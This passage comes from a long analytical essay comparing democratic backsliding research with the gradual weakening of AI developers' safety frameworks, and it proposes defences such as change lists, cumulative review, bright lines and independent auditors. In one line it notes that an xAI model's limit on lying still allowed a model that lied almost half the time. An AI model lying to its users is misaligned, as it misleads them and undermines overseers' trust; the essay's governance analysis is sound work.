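| Legal burdens on critics | Absent: none documented over the frameworks | Present: subpoenas to at least seven nonprofits | Unclear: one subpoena reportedly sought messages about SB 53 | Present: exit agreements, subpoenas, the Pentagon's designation | Absent: none documented |
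| Longer terms or mandates | Absent: no election to postpone | Absent: nobody extended a term | Absent: the EU postponed duties, not elections | Absent: no term involved | Absent: no term involved |
| Exceptions that become the rule | Present: Anthropic's exception for careless rivals became its normal position | Unclear: the profit-making arm began with a cap on returns and later lost it | Absent: the EU has postponed its high-risk duties only once | Absent: one urgent designation so far | Present: about half of active command-line users gave Claude Code a standing permission |
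| Valid rules with a bad joint effect | Present: Anthropic's detailed promises sit outside the document it wrote to comply with SB 53 | Present: overlapping boards weaken the foundation's power to remove directors | Unclear: a freeze on state laws could start before federal audits do | Unclear: contracts, redactions and narrow whistleblower law may add up | Unclear: Peterson's model predicts it, but without data |
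| Fast or unannounced change | Present: companies' accounts omitted about three in ten material changes | Absent: OpenAI published its first plan ten months before converting | Unclear: the EU's delay came nine days before the deadline, after months of debate | Present: OpenAI's exit agreements forbade staff to mention them | Present: auto mode became Claude Code's default in under five months |

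Hungary under Fidesz showed at least six of the seven signs. None of the AI cases clearly shows more than three, and the lawmakers clearly show none, largely because they acted in public and preemption has not become law. But several signs are marked "absent" only because there was nothing to capture or amend. For example, a company that has always judged its own compliance does better in the first row than one that set up an independent committee and then weakened it.

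### Where AI developers differ from states

An elected leader usually has to win control of the legislature before changing the rules. In Kaufman's data, the governing party held an absolute majority in 20 of 22 backsliding countries, but in only 3 of 13 countries where leaders with doubtful commitment to democracy took office and backsliding did not follow. An AI developer has equivalent control from the day it publishes a safety framework. It wrote the rules, and no higher law stops it from rewriting them, although California requires it to give a justification. Outsiders therefore never see a struggle for control, which might have alerted them if this were happening in a country's government.

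The word "backsliding" also implies an earlier high standard, which most developers never reached. Stelling and colleagues judged the twelve frameworks by the standards of industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. If a framework states no limit, the company can come to accept more risk without changing the text. A framework that has never got worse may have been poor from the start, though even a weak one can contain a promise worth keeping, as Anthropic's did.

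Voters can remove a government, but the pressure on an AI developer comes mainly from customers and rivals. Customers can switch companies more easily than citizens can move to another country. But they mostly choose based on price and what the model can do, and a dangerous model could harm many people who were never customers. Rivals may gain when a cautious developer slows down. A developer's staff are probably the closest thing it has to an electorate. In 2023, OpenAI's staff used their power to bring back the chief executive, overriding the board that was supposed to check him.

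AI developers also have more good reasons than governments to revise their rules, and they revise them faster. Venezuela's decline took almost two decades by Kaufman's dates, while Anthropic put five versions of its policy into force between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Five constitutions in five months would be a crisis for a country, but a company whose models change every few months may learn enough to justify several revisions a year. The number of revisions is therefore weak evidence of whether oversight is weakening.

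### A verdict on each sign

1. Capture of the referees transfers with changes. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve companies zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. Observers should first ask whether a referee exists at all, and then who appoints it, who grants it access and who can stop it publishing.

2. A change to the amendment rules first transfers with changes. It is useless for frameworks, which companies can rewrite anyway, but valuable for charters, trusts and federal law. If OpenAI's foundation gave up its special shares, or Anthropic's stockholders used their power to alter its trust, many later changes would become easier.

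3. Legal burdens on critics transfers almost unchanged. Companies and governments both use contracts, lawsuits and public money against critics, and observers can ask the same question of each: does the demand go further than its stated purpose requires?

4. Longer terms or mandates fails, because chief executives face no election that they could postpone. The nearest equivalent is a longer gap between checks, but that would have flagged two changes with ordinary explanations: Anthropic's, which was meant to avoid rushed tests, and Microsoft's, which its changelog attributes to regulatory obligations.

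5. Exceptions that become the rule transfers. Governments renew an emergency, while companies tend to move an exception from a footnote into the main text. This makes the sign fairly easy to check, since anyone with the old versions can follow one clause through them.

6. Valid rules with a bad joint effect transfers, but it is weaker evidence of intent. One parliamentary majority wrote nearly all of Hungary's new rules. The rules for AI come from competing companies and several legislatures, so a harmful combination may have no designer.

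7. Fast or unannounced change transfers with changes. Speed is a poor signal for AI, but silence is a good one. Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced at the same address or under the same version label without any new identifier, and two of the replacements changed a commitment materially. A changelog doesn't settle the matter either if readers can't check it. Anthropic's lists the changes across four versions of its compliance framework, but the company has withdrawn the three earlier texts.

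### The dispute over measuring backsliding

Most of these verdicts rely on somebody's judgement of what counts as capture or a material change. Political scientists have the same problem, and it has led them to disagree about whether democracy is declining worldwide.

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, relies largely on experts who rate individual countries. It counted 11 countries moving towards autocracy in 2003 and 42 in 2023, according to Science News' *Is U.S. democracy in decline?* Little and Meng (2024), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, looked for the same decline in facts that qualified people would record in the same way:

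- Ruling parties have lost elections at a fairly constant rate since the late 1990s.
- Winners' shares of votes and seats have, if anything, fallen.
- Between 2000 and 2018, leaders reached a term limit 234 times, tried to get round it 60 times and succeeded 34 times, with no clear trend.
- Governments have jailed more journalists since about 2000, but killings of journalists for their work have fallen since about 2008.

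Little and Meng offer two explanations for the gap. Experts may have become harsher as news coverage of backsliding increased, or leaders may have switched to subtler methods that the counts miss. They think the first explains at least part of it, because subtle methods that worked should have helped incumbents win more elections. They accept that Hungary and some other countries did backslide, and they don't rule out a wider decline that only judgement can detect.

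Relying on election results is reasonable when estimating a global average, but it would have given poor warning in Hungary. The country held no parliamentary election between 2010 and 2014, and by 2014 Fidesz had already rewritten most of the rules that limited its power.

In *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, Knutsen, Marquardt and other V-Dem researchers reply that apparently objective data also contain hidden judgements. They argue that a focus on elections leaves out the courts, press and civil liberties, where recent leaders have done much of their damage. Among the more democratic countries, Little and Meng's summary index has a correlation of only 0.16 with V-Dem's index of electoral democracy, so the two measure very different things. Knutsen and colleagues also found little sign that V-Dem's experts had become more pessimistic in their ratings.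 V-Dem's statistical model can adjust for one unusually harsh expert, but they concede that it probably couldn't correct for every expert becoming harsher at once.

In a later reply, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng point out that none of their critics disputes the stability of electoral competition, and that the rival indices differ only modestly. *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (2024) uses observable facts to predict the established indices and finds "a stasis or—at most—a modest decline", which falls between the two camps' positions.

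The most direct test of expert pessimism came from within V-Dem. Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025), in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, surveyed 334 V-Dem experts, 88 per cent of whom thought global democracy had declined over the past decade. The researchers asked roughly half of them for this global view before asking about the country they knew best. On a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial improvement), these experts rated their own country's democracy at 0.31, compared with 0.35 for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. They also rated their country's restaurants lower, at 0.63 compared with 0.71, a statistically significant difference.

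Thinking about the state of the world made experts gloomier about dinner, but didn't detectably change their views on the subject they knew well. This is somewhat reassuring about V-Dem's ratings. But the results don't rule out a modest effect, and the order of two survey questions is a much weaker influence than ten years of alarming headlines.

### Which AI indicators are counts

AI oversight has no indicator as clear as an election result. An evidence brief from Democratic Erosion (2024) sorts measures of democratic backsliding into more subjective measures, more objective measures and records of events. The AI indicators used so far fall into much the same groups.

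| Indicator | Kind | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a promise is still in a framework | Count | A company can keep the words and reinterpret them |
| Releases that a safety committee delayed | Count | More delays may mean stricter oversight or riskier models |
| Share of an agent's requests that users approve | Count | Most requests are harmless |
| Subpoenas, lawsuits and reported incidents | Count of events | Somebody has to come forward |
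| Share of material changes that a company did not announce | Judgement | Coders disagree about what counts as announced |
| Grades for a framework | Judgement | Graders may become stricter over time |
| How much a company's AI progress has sped up | Judgement that looks like a count | METR's public data supported anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times |

The most useful measure would probably be how often someone outside management stopped, delayed or changed a model. It would show whether a check had any effect, much as lost elections do. But companies rarely publish this information, and the two formal delays at OpenAI are public mainly because a witness described them at a trial.

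Judgements are still useful if the people making them show how much the results depend on who is judging. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* rates six AI governance arrangements on six dimensions, and its author warns that another analyst could reasonably disagree about borderline cases. Zhu measured the disagreement. In a sample of fifty commitments, Zhu's coding put the strict rate of silence at 58 per cent, while two Claude models put it at 52 and 55 per cent. The models also agreed with each other more closely than with Zhu. They may have applied the rules more consistently, or they may make the same mistakes because they come from one company. V-Dem would have the second problem if all its experts changed together.

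Little and Meng's worry about media attention also applies to AI. Watchdogs now log policy edits, researchers compare versions line by line and an institute publishes grades, so they would find more erosion than anyone found in 2023 even if companies' behavior had not changed. They also find the most erosion where companies disclose the most, so a ranking based on documented retreats would penalize more open companies. Anthropic's marked-up copies make it easy for critics to list what it loosened, while Zhu could not calculate a rate of silence for xAI because there were no accounts to check.

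### A false alarm and a missed warning

Two revisions give misleading first impressions. Meta's switch from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" looks like a clear weakening of oversight, while Google DeepMind's "sharpened" threshold for AI that speeds up AI research looks like a minor wording change.

The full texts, which Zhu reproduces, show that Meta's old rule also required the company to reduce a high-risk model's danger to a moderate level, not just to shelve the model. The new rule keeps that target and requires strong evidence that the safeguards meet it. The change is defensible, because a flat ban would keep back even a model whose safeguards worked. Zhu counted it as a weakening only because the study counts all mixed changes that way. Leaving out mixed changes lowers the share of weakenings across all the companies from 75 to 70 per cent.

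Besides removing the 2x figure and the dates, Google DeepMind narrowed what the threshold covers. The old threshold covered a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development substantially, while the new one covers only a model that "has been used" in this way. An outsider could once have argued from test results that a model was able to cause such an acceleration. Now the acceleration has to have happened, and the evidence for that is mostly inside the company. METR's difficulties show how hard it is to measure a doubling, which is a possible defence of the changes. That is a reason for the company to explain how it will measure progress instead, but it doesn't explain why the ability to accelerate research no longer counts.

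| Question | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Who gained discretion? | Meta, which judges the evidence about its safeguards | Google DeepMind, which decides what counts as a historical rate |
| Did another check replace the old one? | Yes, a standard of evidence for release | No |
| Did the company disclose the change? | Yes, with the old and new wording | Only in part: it did not mention that the figure had gone |
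| Can anyone reverse it? | Meta can restore the rule, but nobody could recall published model weights | Google DeepMind can restore the wording, but an acceleration would already have happened |

The questions about a replacement and about disclosure separate the two cases better than those about discretion and reversibility, since both companies gained discretion and both could restore the old text tomorrow. Whether a company can undo what it does under the new rule matters more, and there the danger is more obvious with Meta's change. The case for that change therefore depends on how strictly Meta applies the new standard of evidence, which outsiders can't yet judge from the text.

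Disclosure would also be a poor test if used alone, since Anthropic was open about ending its promise to pause.

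## Which defences carry over to AI

Warning signs are useful only if someone can act on them in time. Democracies have a mixed record of doing so. Many regain part of what they lost, but since the 1990s few recoveries have lasted.

### How often democracies recover

In *How democracies prevail*, Boese, Edgell and colleagues (2021) distinguish two kinds of resilience. A democracy shows onset resilience if it avoids a substantial decline, and breakdown resilience if a decline begins but stops before the country becomes an autocracy. They define a substantial decline as a loss of at least 0.1 on V-Dem's index of electoral democracy, which runs from 0 to 1. They found 96 such declines in democracies between 1900 and 2019, 59 of which began after 1992.

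Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2024), in *When Autocratization is Reversed*, study countries where democracy declines and soon afterwards rises, at least partly in reaction to the decline. V-Dem now calls this a U-turn. An autocracy that becomes harsher and then relaxes also counts, even if it never becomes a democracy. Nord presented newer totals in November 2025, and V-Dem's policy brief *U-turns* gives separate figures for declines that began in democracies.

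Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (*The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, 2025) think the U-turn figures are too hopeful. They count only countries that returned to democracy after an authoritarian episode, and ask whether each then kept its level of democracy for five years. Somer and McCoy (*Alarm or Caution?*, 2026) look only at gradual backsliding and ask whether countries regained their original level.

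| Question | Period | Answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many completed declines ended without a breakdown of democracy? | 1900–2019 | 19 of 84 (23%) | Boese and colleagues |
| How many declines, in any kind of country, became U-turns? | 1900–2023 | 102 of 198 (52%) | Nord |
| How many declines that began in a democracy became U-turns after a breakdown? | 1900–2023 | 46% | V-Dem |
| How many returns to democracy lasted five years? | Before 1994 | 81.8% | Bianchi and colleagues |
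| How many returns to democracy lasted five years? | Since 1994 | 10.5% | Bianchi and colleagues |
| How many backsliding countries fully recovered? | Since 1990 | 4 of 25, only one of them for over five years | Somer and McCoy |

The studies disagree even about which recent recoveries lasted. Bianchi and colleagues count only Mali and Malawi, though both stopped being democracies in the sixth year. Somer and McCoy count only Sri Lanka, which Bianchi and colleagues use to show how hard repair is. The two teams use different indices and rules, but both find that lasting recovery is rare.

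Timing also seems to matter. According to V-Dem, the decline in successful cases stopped an average of about four years after it began, and the reversal came by about the sixth year. As of January 2025, no democracy except possibly Bolivia had regained its earlier level after declining for more than ten years. Hungarian voters removed Fidesz after sixteen years, so a full recovery there would be another exception. The pattern doesn't prove that acting early causes success, since some declines may last long because the opposition is weak.

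### What opponents did

*Resisting Backsliding* (Gamboa, 2022) compares Venezuela, where President Hugo Chávez eroded democracy, with Colombia, where President Álvaro Uribe tried to but failed. It attributes the difference to what the two oppositions did. They could work through institutions, such as courts, elections and the legislature, or outside them, through strikes, boycotts or coups. Their goal could be moderate, to stop or amend a particular measure, or radical, to remove the president before his term ended.

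Radical action outside institutions is the riskiest. If it fails, the leader has an excuse to prosecute opponents, and audiences at home and abroad are more likely to accept the prosecutions. Venezuela's opposition tried a coup in 2002 and a general strike, then boycotted the 2005 legislative elections, which helped Chávez's party take complete control of the legislature. Colombia's opposition mostly fought individual measures in Congress and the courts. In February 2010 the Constitutional Court struck down a referendum that could have given Uribe a third term. Judges Uribe had appointed helped to block it, according to a review of the book by Global Americans.

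Uribe was more popular than Chávez, and Gamboa argues that Venezuela's opposition started out stronger than Colombia's, so neither popularity nor resources explains the result well. But oppositions may also choose courts because the courts still work, and comparing two countries can't fully separate the effect of the strategy from the effect of working courts. Gamboa later wrote in *How Oppositions Fight Back* that moderate tactics depend on people at home and abroad caring about democracy, and that this support was too weak in El Salvador. Gamboa also told Gultasli in *By the Time the Authoritarian Threat Becomes Evident, It's Usually Too Late* that institutions work better early in the process than late. The University of Notre Dame's *Lessons from Venezuela's democratic collapse* quotes Gamboa as saying that using both kinds of strategy together would probably be more powerful in highly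 authoritarian settings.

Opponents often can't agree on a strategy because they disagree about whether there is a threat. Somer and McCoy divide them into three groups. Cautioners see some violations but no imminent danger, so they favour normal opposition. Alarmists see an imminent danger and want extraordinary measures. Strategic alarmists also see the danger but mostly stick to normal politics, because they doubt the public would support anything more.

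All three groups appeared in Turkey in 2010, when the government put 26 constitutional amendments to a single vote. Most of them extended civil liberties or social rights, and a few opened the way to packing the courts. Many voters who wanted democratic reform weighed the amendments one by one, found more good than bad, and supported the package under the motto "Insufficient but Yes". Somer and McCoy suggest that agreeing on how to interpret a threat may matter even more than interpreting it correctly. It would therefore help if cautioners and alarmists at least had the same facts.

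### A duty to list every change

Zhu proposes an enumeration duty for AI developers. A company would have to list each material change to a commitment and state whether it strengthens or weakens that commitment, in a form readers can check against the text. California's law requires only a justification.

Legislatures already do something similar, since a bill that amends a statute normally identifies the words it deletes and inserts. That didn't protect Hungary, where Fidesz published its amendments and had the votes to pass them anyway. Opponents can learn about changes from a list, but it doesn't give them the power to block any. A list would still add more for AI than it does for legislation, because developers leave so many changes out of their own accounts of what changed. For example, under a footnote in OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model adapted from one below the High danger level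 will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, and this isn't covered by any of the twelve items in the changelog.

Auditors also need the list, because an auditor who checks a company against its current framework will treat every unannounced loosening as the normal standard. The EU's AI Office receives each update from companies that signed the Code of Practice, so it could start comparing versions now, without a new law.

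A redline provides most of this with little effort, but readers would still need to know the direction of each change, meaning whether it strengthens or weakens the policy. Anthropic's redline for version 3.1 of its policy contains fifteen edits. Zhu found that six were editorial and that the other nine produced five material changes. Anthropic did not state the direction of two of those five in anything it published. People can also disagree about direction, since 54 of the 306 changes that Zhu traced in existing commitments moved both ways at once.

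A company could respond to the duty by making fewer specific promises, and so have less to list. It could also keep the text and reinterpret it, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex. Lawmakers could reduce the second problem by requiring a company to publish a new interpretation before relying on it.

### Reviewing changes together

A complete list would show readers each change, just as Turkey's voters could see all 26 amendments, but it wouldn't show the combined effect. In a cumulative review, reviewers identify what the people in charge can do now that they couldn't do before the first change.

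Colombia's Constitutional Court came close to this. In 2005 it let President Uribe run for a second term. In 2010 it refused to allow a third, partly because twelve years in office would have given one president too much influence over the bodies meant to check the presidency. The two proposals were similar, but the second would have added to the effects of the first. The EU's Article 7 procedure was also meant to address whole systems, though in Hungary's case ministers never reached a vote.

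Nobody outside the companies has this job for AI. The EU's Code of Practice requires a yearly review of each framework, but the developer conducts it. The AI Office or an evaluator embedded in a company could take on the job, and the history of Anthropic's promise to pause shows what they might ask.

| Version | Change | Question about this change alone | Question about all changes so far |
|---|---|---|---|
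| 2.0, October 2024 | A general promise to "pause" becomes, where ASL-3 safeguards are not ready, a promise to "act promptly"; executives may approve interim measures; a footnote covers careless rivals | Do the interim measures protect as well as the full ones? The policy requires it | Can outsiders tell when Anthropic must stop? Less easily, because executives judge the measures |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Could anyone define them well so early? Perhaps not | Is there a published point at which the next level begins? Not necessarily |
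| 2.2, May 2025 | The ASL-3 security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Are insiders a likely threat? Anthropic argued that few could steal the weights | Does the promise to pause still demand as much? No, because part of it depends on this standard |
| 3.0, February 2026 | The promise to pause goes; risk reports arrive | Is candour better than a promise the company might not keep? Arguably | What could an outsider cite to get a model stopped? Mainly a duty to delay in two narrow situations |
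| 3.4, July 2026 | At least 200 staff, instead of everyone with regular clearance, see the full risk reports | Are 200 readers enough? Possibly | Are the reports as strong a replacement as when they arrived? Slightly weaker |

Each change can be defended on its own. Zhu found no mention of the first one in Anthropic's account, so a reviewer who relied on the changelog would have missed it. Anthropic could reply that a narrower promise survived, since version 2.2 still committed it to pause training a more capable model until the ASL-3 security standard was in place. But the same version relaxed that standard, which made the promise easier to keep without changing its wording. A reviewer who considered only whether insiders were a likely threat would not have noticed this effect on the promise.

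The last two steps look different depending on what a reviewer compares them with. Version 3.0 gives up a promise that was general in version 1.0 but already had exceptions in version 2.2. The July change looks like a minor administrative edit unless the reviewer remembers that the risk reports were part of what Anthropic offered in place of the promise.

A fair reviewer would also credit what Anthropic added, including the embedded evaluators and the trust's power to request outside reviews. The table benefits from hindsight. In October 2024 nobody outside Anthropic could have known that the promise would disappear sixteen months later, so a reviewer could have recorded a loosening but would have had little reason to object strongly. The choice of starting point can also bias a review, since a company that began with an unrealistic promise will seem to retreat whatever it does. These are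 reasons to have the reviewer publish a running comparison and demand explanations, but not to let it veto every revision.

### Bright lines with a named response

Weingast's remedy for gradual abuse was a line that everyone had agreed on beforehand. Presidential term limits are about as clear as such a line can be, yet by Little and Meng's count, most attempts to get around them succeeded. In Colombia the limit held because a court was able and willing to enforce it.

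AI developers have tended to make their thresholds less clear. Zhu found that they repeatedly removed numbers from thresholds when revising them. The Korean company Naver, for example, had aimed to test its AI systems for loss-of-control risks every quarter, or sooner if their performance rose sixfold. Its new framework replaces the sixfold trigger with separate criteria on context, use and impact.

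Naver's change may be an improvement, because a sixfold rise in performance might have little to do with danger. The main drawback of a bright-line rule is that it can bind a developer to the wrong measure. xAI's limit on lying was clear, but it allowed a model that lied almost half the time. Strict rules also encourage developers to interpret them narrowly, as xAI did when it exempted a coding model from the same limit.

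The response to crossing a line matters as much as the line itself. When OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, it paused only part of its work instead of halting development. Karnofsky's argument about incentives applies here too, since a response that would badly hurt a company discourages it from admitting that it has crossed the line. Gamboa's cases suggest that moderate responses could reduce this problem, because opponents found them easier to justify and could repeat them.

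A developer could therefore agree to a series of responses. If the developer could not rule out that a model had crossed a line, it would tell an outside reviewer within days and restrict internal use until the reviewer reported. A halt would follow only if the reviewer found the safeguards inadequate. The first response would be limited enough for the developer to carry out even when it was unsure, and outsiders could easily tell if it had not done so. The arrangement works only if the reviewer can also decide that a line has been crossed. Otherwise, the developer could avoid every response by not reporting.

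### Entrenchment

A bright-line rule gives little protection if the company can change it the week before breaking it. Entrenchment prevents this by requiring someone else's consent to any change, or at least a long notice period.

In states, entrenchment protects whatever rules are in force, good or bad, as Hungary's cardinal laws did. Bianchi and colleagues describe how, after Poland's Law and Justice party lost power in 2023, its appointees on the Constitutional Tribunal obstructed the new government's reforms, which an allied president could also veto. The new government could either wait or set a bad example by breaking the rules to remove the appointees. Entrenchment also fails if the rule that creates it is easier to change than the rules it protects, as was the case with Hungary's four-fifths rule.

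No company has entrenched its safety framework. OpenAI and Anthropic have entrenched parts of their corporate structure, but both arrangements have a gap like the Hungarian one, because OpenAI's foundation can give up its special shares and Anthropic's stockholders can alter its trust.

Technical rules are poor candidates for entrenchment because they go out of date quickly. Anthropic was able to drop its rushed three-monthly tests after about a year because it needed nobody else's agreement. If a statute had set the interval, Anthropic might have had to keep running worse tests until legislators changed the law. Procedural duties are better candidates, such as publishing a framework, listing changes to it, giving notice and admitting outside evaluators. These are useful whichever abilities turn out to be dangerous. Statute would protect these duties most strongly, although Congress could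 still override a state law.

### Overseers the developer does not control

Courts have the best record of any defence in the quantitative studies. Boese and colleagues found that strong judicial constraints on the executive were associated with both kinds of resilience, while a richer economy was associated only with avoiding a decline. According to V-Dem, protecting the integrity of elections, including the independence of the bodies that run them, played a role in almost half of U-turns between 2000 and 2023. V-Dem also reports that legislatures can do very little once a decline has started. These findings are correlations, and countries with strong courts may have other advantages.

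AI overseers usually lack independence in at least one respect. Anthropic's board and trust belong to the structure they oversee, and METR relies on Anthropic for access. The EU's AI Office is more independent of developers, but it is part of the Commission and so is open to political pressure.

Researchers and legislators have proposed audits that would fill some of these gaps. Zhu draws on Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, who argue that a company's internal audits can't replace outside ones, and on Sasha Costanza-Chock and colleagues, who want the law to require disclosure of key audit findings so that others can check the auditors. Amodei wants every leading developer to accept embedded evaluators, and the House draft of June 2026 would have required audits twice a year.

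Even with access, such auditors would not be independent if the developer chose and paid them, because they would have a reason to keep it happy. A regulator could assign the auditors and pay them from a levy on all large developers. The law could also let them publish their conclusions, with a third party deciding which details must stay secret. Secure tenure matters too. It meant that Colombia's judges could rule against Uribe even though he had appointed some of them.

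Strong overseers also create risks. Poland's tribunal was designed to be independent, but once captured it obstructed repair. Officials can also misuse power over a developer, and a federal judge found that the government had penalised Anthropic largely for its criticism. Embedded evaluators create a security risk because anyone with an employee's access could leak secrets or help steal a model's weights. These risks are a reason to have several overseers with separate, limited powers, whose decisions a court can review. This arrangement is slower than a single strong regulator, but it would be harder for a government or company to capture.

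### Acting early and together

Overseers can't act on a change if they learn about it too late, and the people who notice it first often have no power to stop it. A company's staff may notice that a test has been weakened months before anyone else does. Civil groups can publicise the change, officials can demand documents, and courts can issue orders.

Broad coalitions of parties and civic groups have helped reverse many countries' democratic declines, and V-Dem cites some evidence that they work best when opponents build them early. The closest AI example is the coalition that asked two attorneys general in 2025 to block OpenAI's plan to end nonprofit control. OpenAI soon changed the plan. In Gamboa's terms, the coalition pursued a moderate goal through institutions, because it asked officials to use their existing powers to stop one proposal.

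OpenAI's board had tried something more drastic when it dismissed Altman in 2023, and most of the directors responsible lost their seats. Gamboa warns that pursuing radical goals, even through institutions, can provoke a harsher response if the attempt fails. The comparison is loose, since boards ordinarily have the power to dismiss a chief executive. The 2025 coalition also had a large advantage because OpenAI needed the attorneys general not to object.

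The same episode shows that joint action can weaken a check, because OpenAI's staff united against the board. Staff may also lose influence as AI takes over more of their work. Training AI systems to refuse illegal orders would only partly replace people who object to lawful orders.

Early action is harder in AI because the changes come faster. Anthropic's promise to pause lasted less than two and a half years, while the countries that stopped a decline did so within about four years. Groups that wait for each revision before looking for allies will often be late. They could agree beforehand on a modest first step, such as jointly asking for an explanation whenever a company changes a threshold without listing the change. A false alarm would then do little damage to their credibility.

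Warnings can also discourage the people they are meant to rally. Somer and McCoy recount that after Venezuela's opposition called the 2004 recall vote fraudulent, it struggled to persuade its own supporters to vote in local elections later that year. Critics who tell the public that every voluntary promise by an AI company is worthless could similarly discourage people from objecting when a company drops one.
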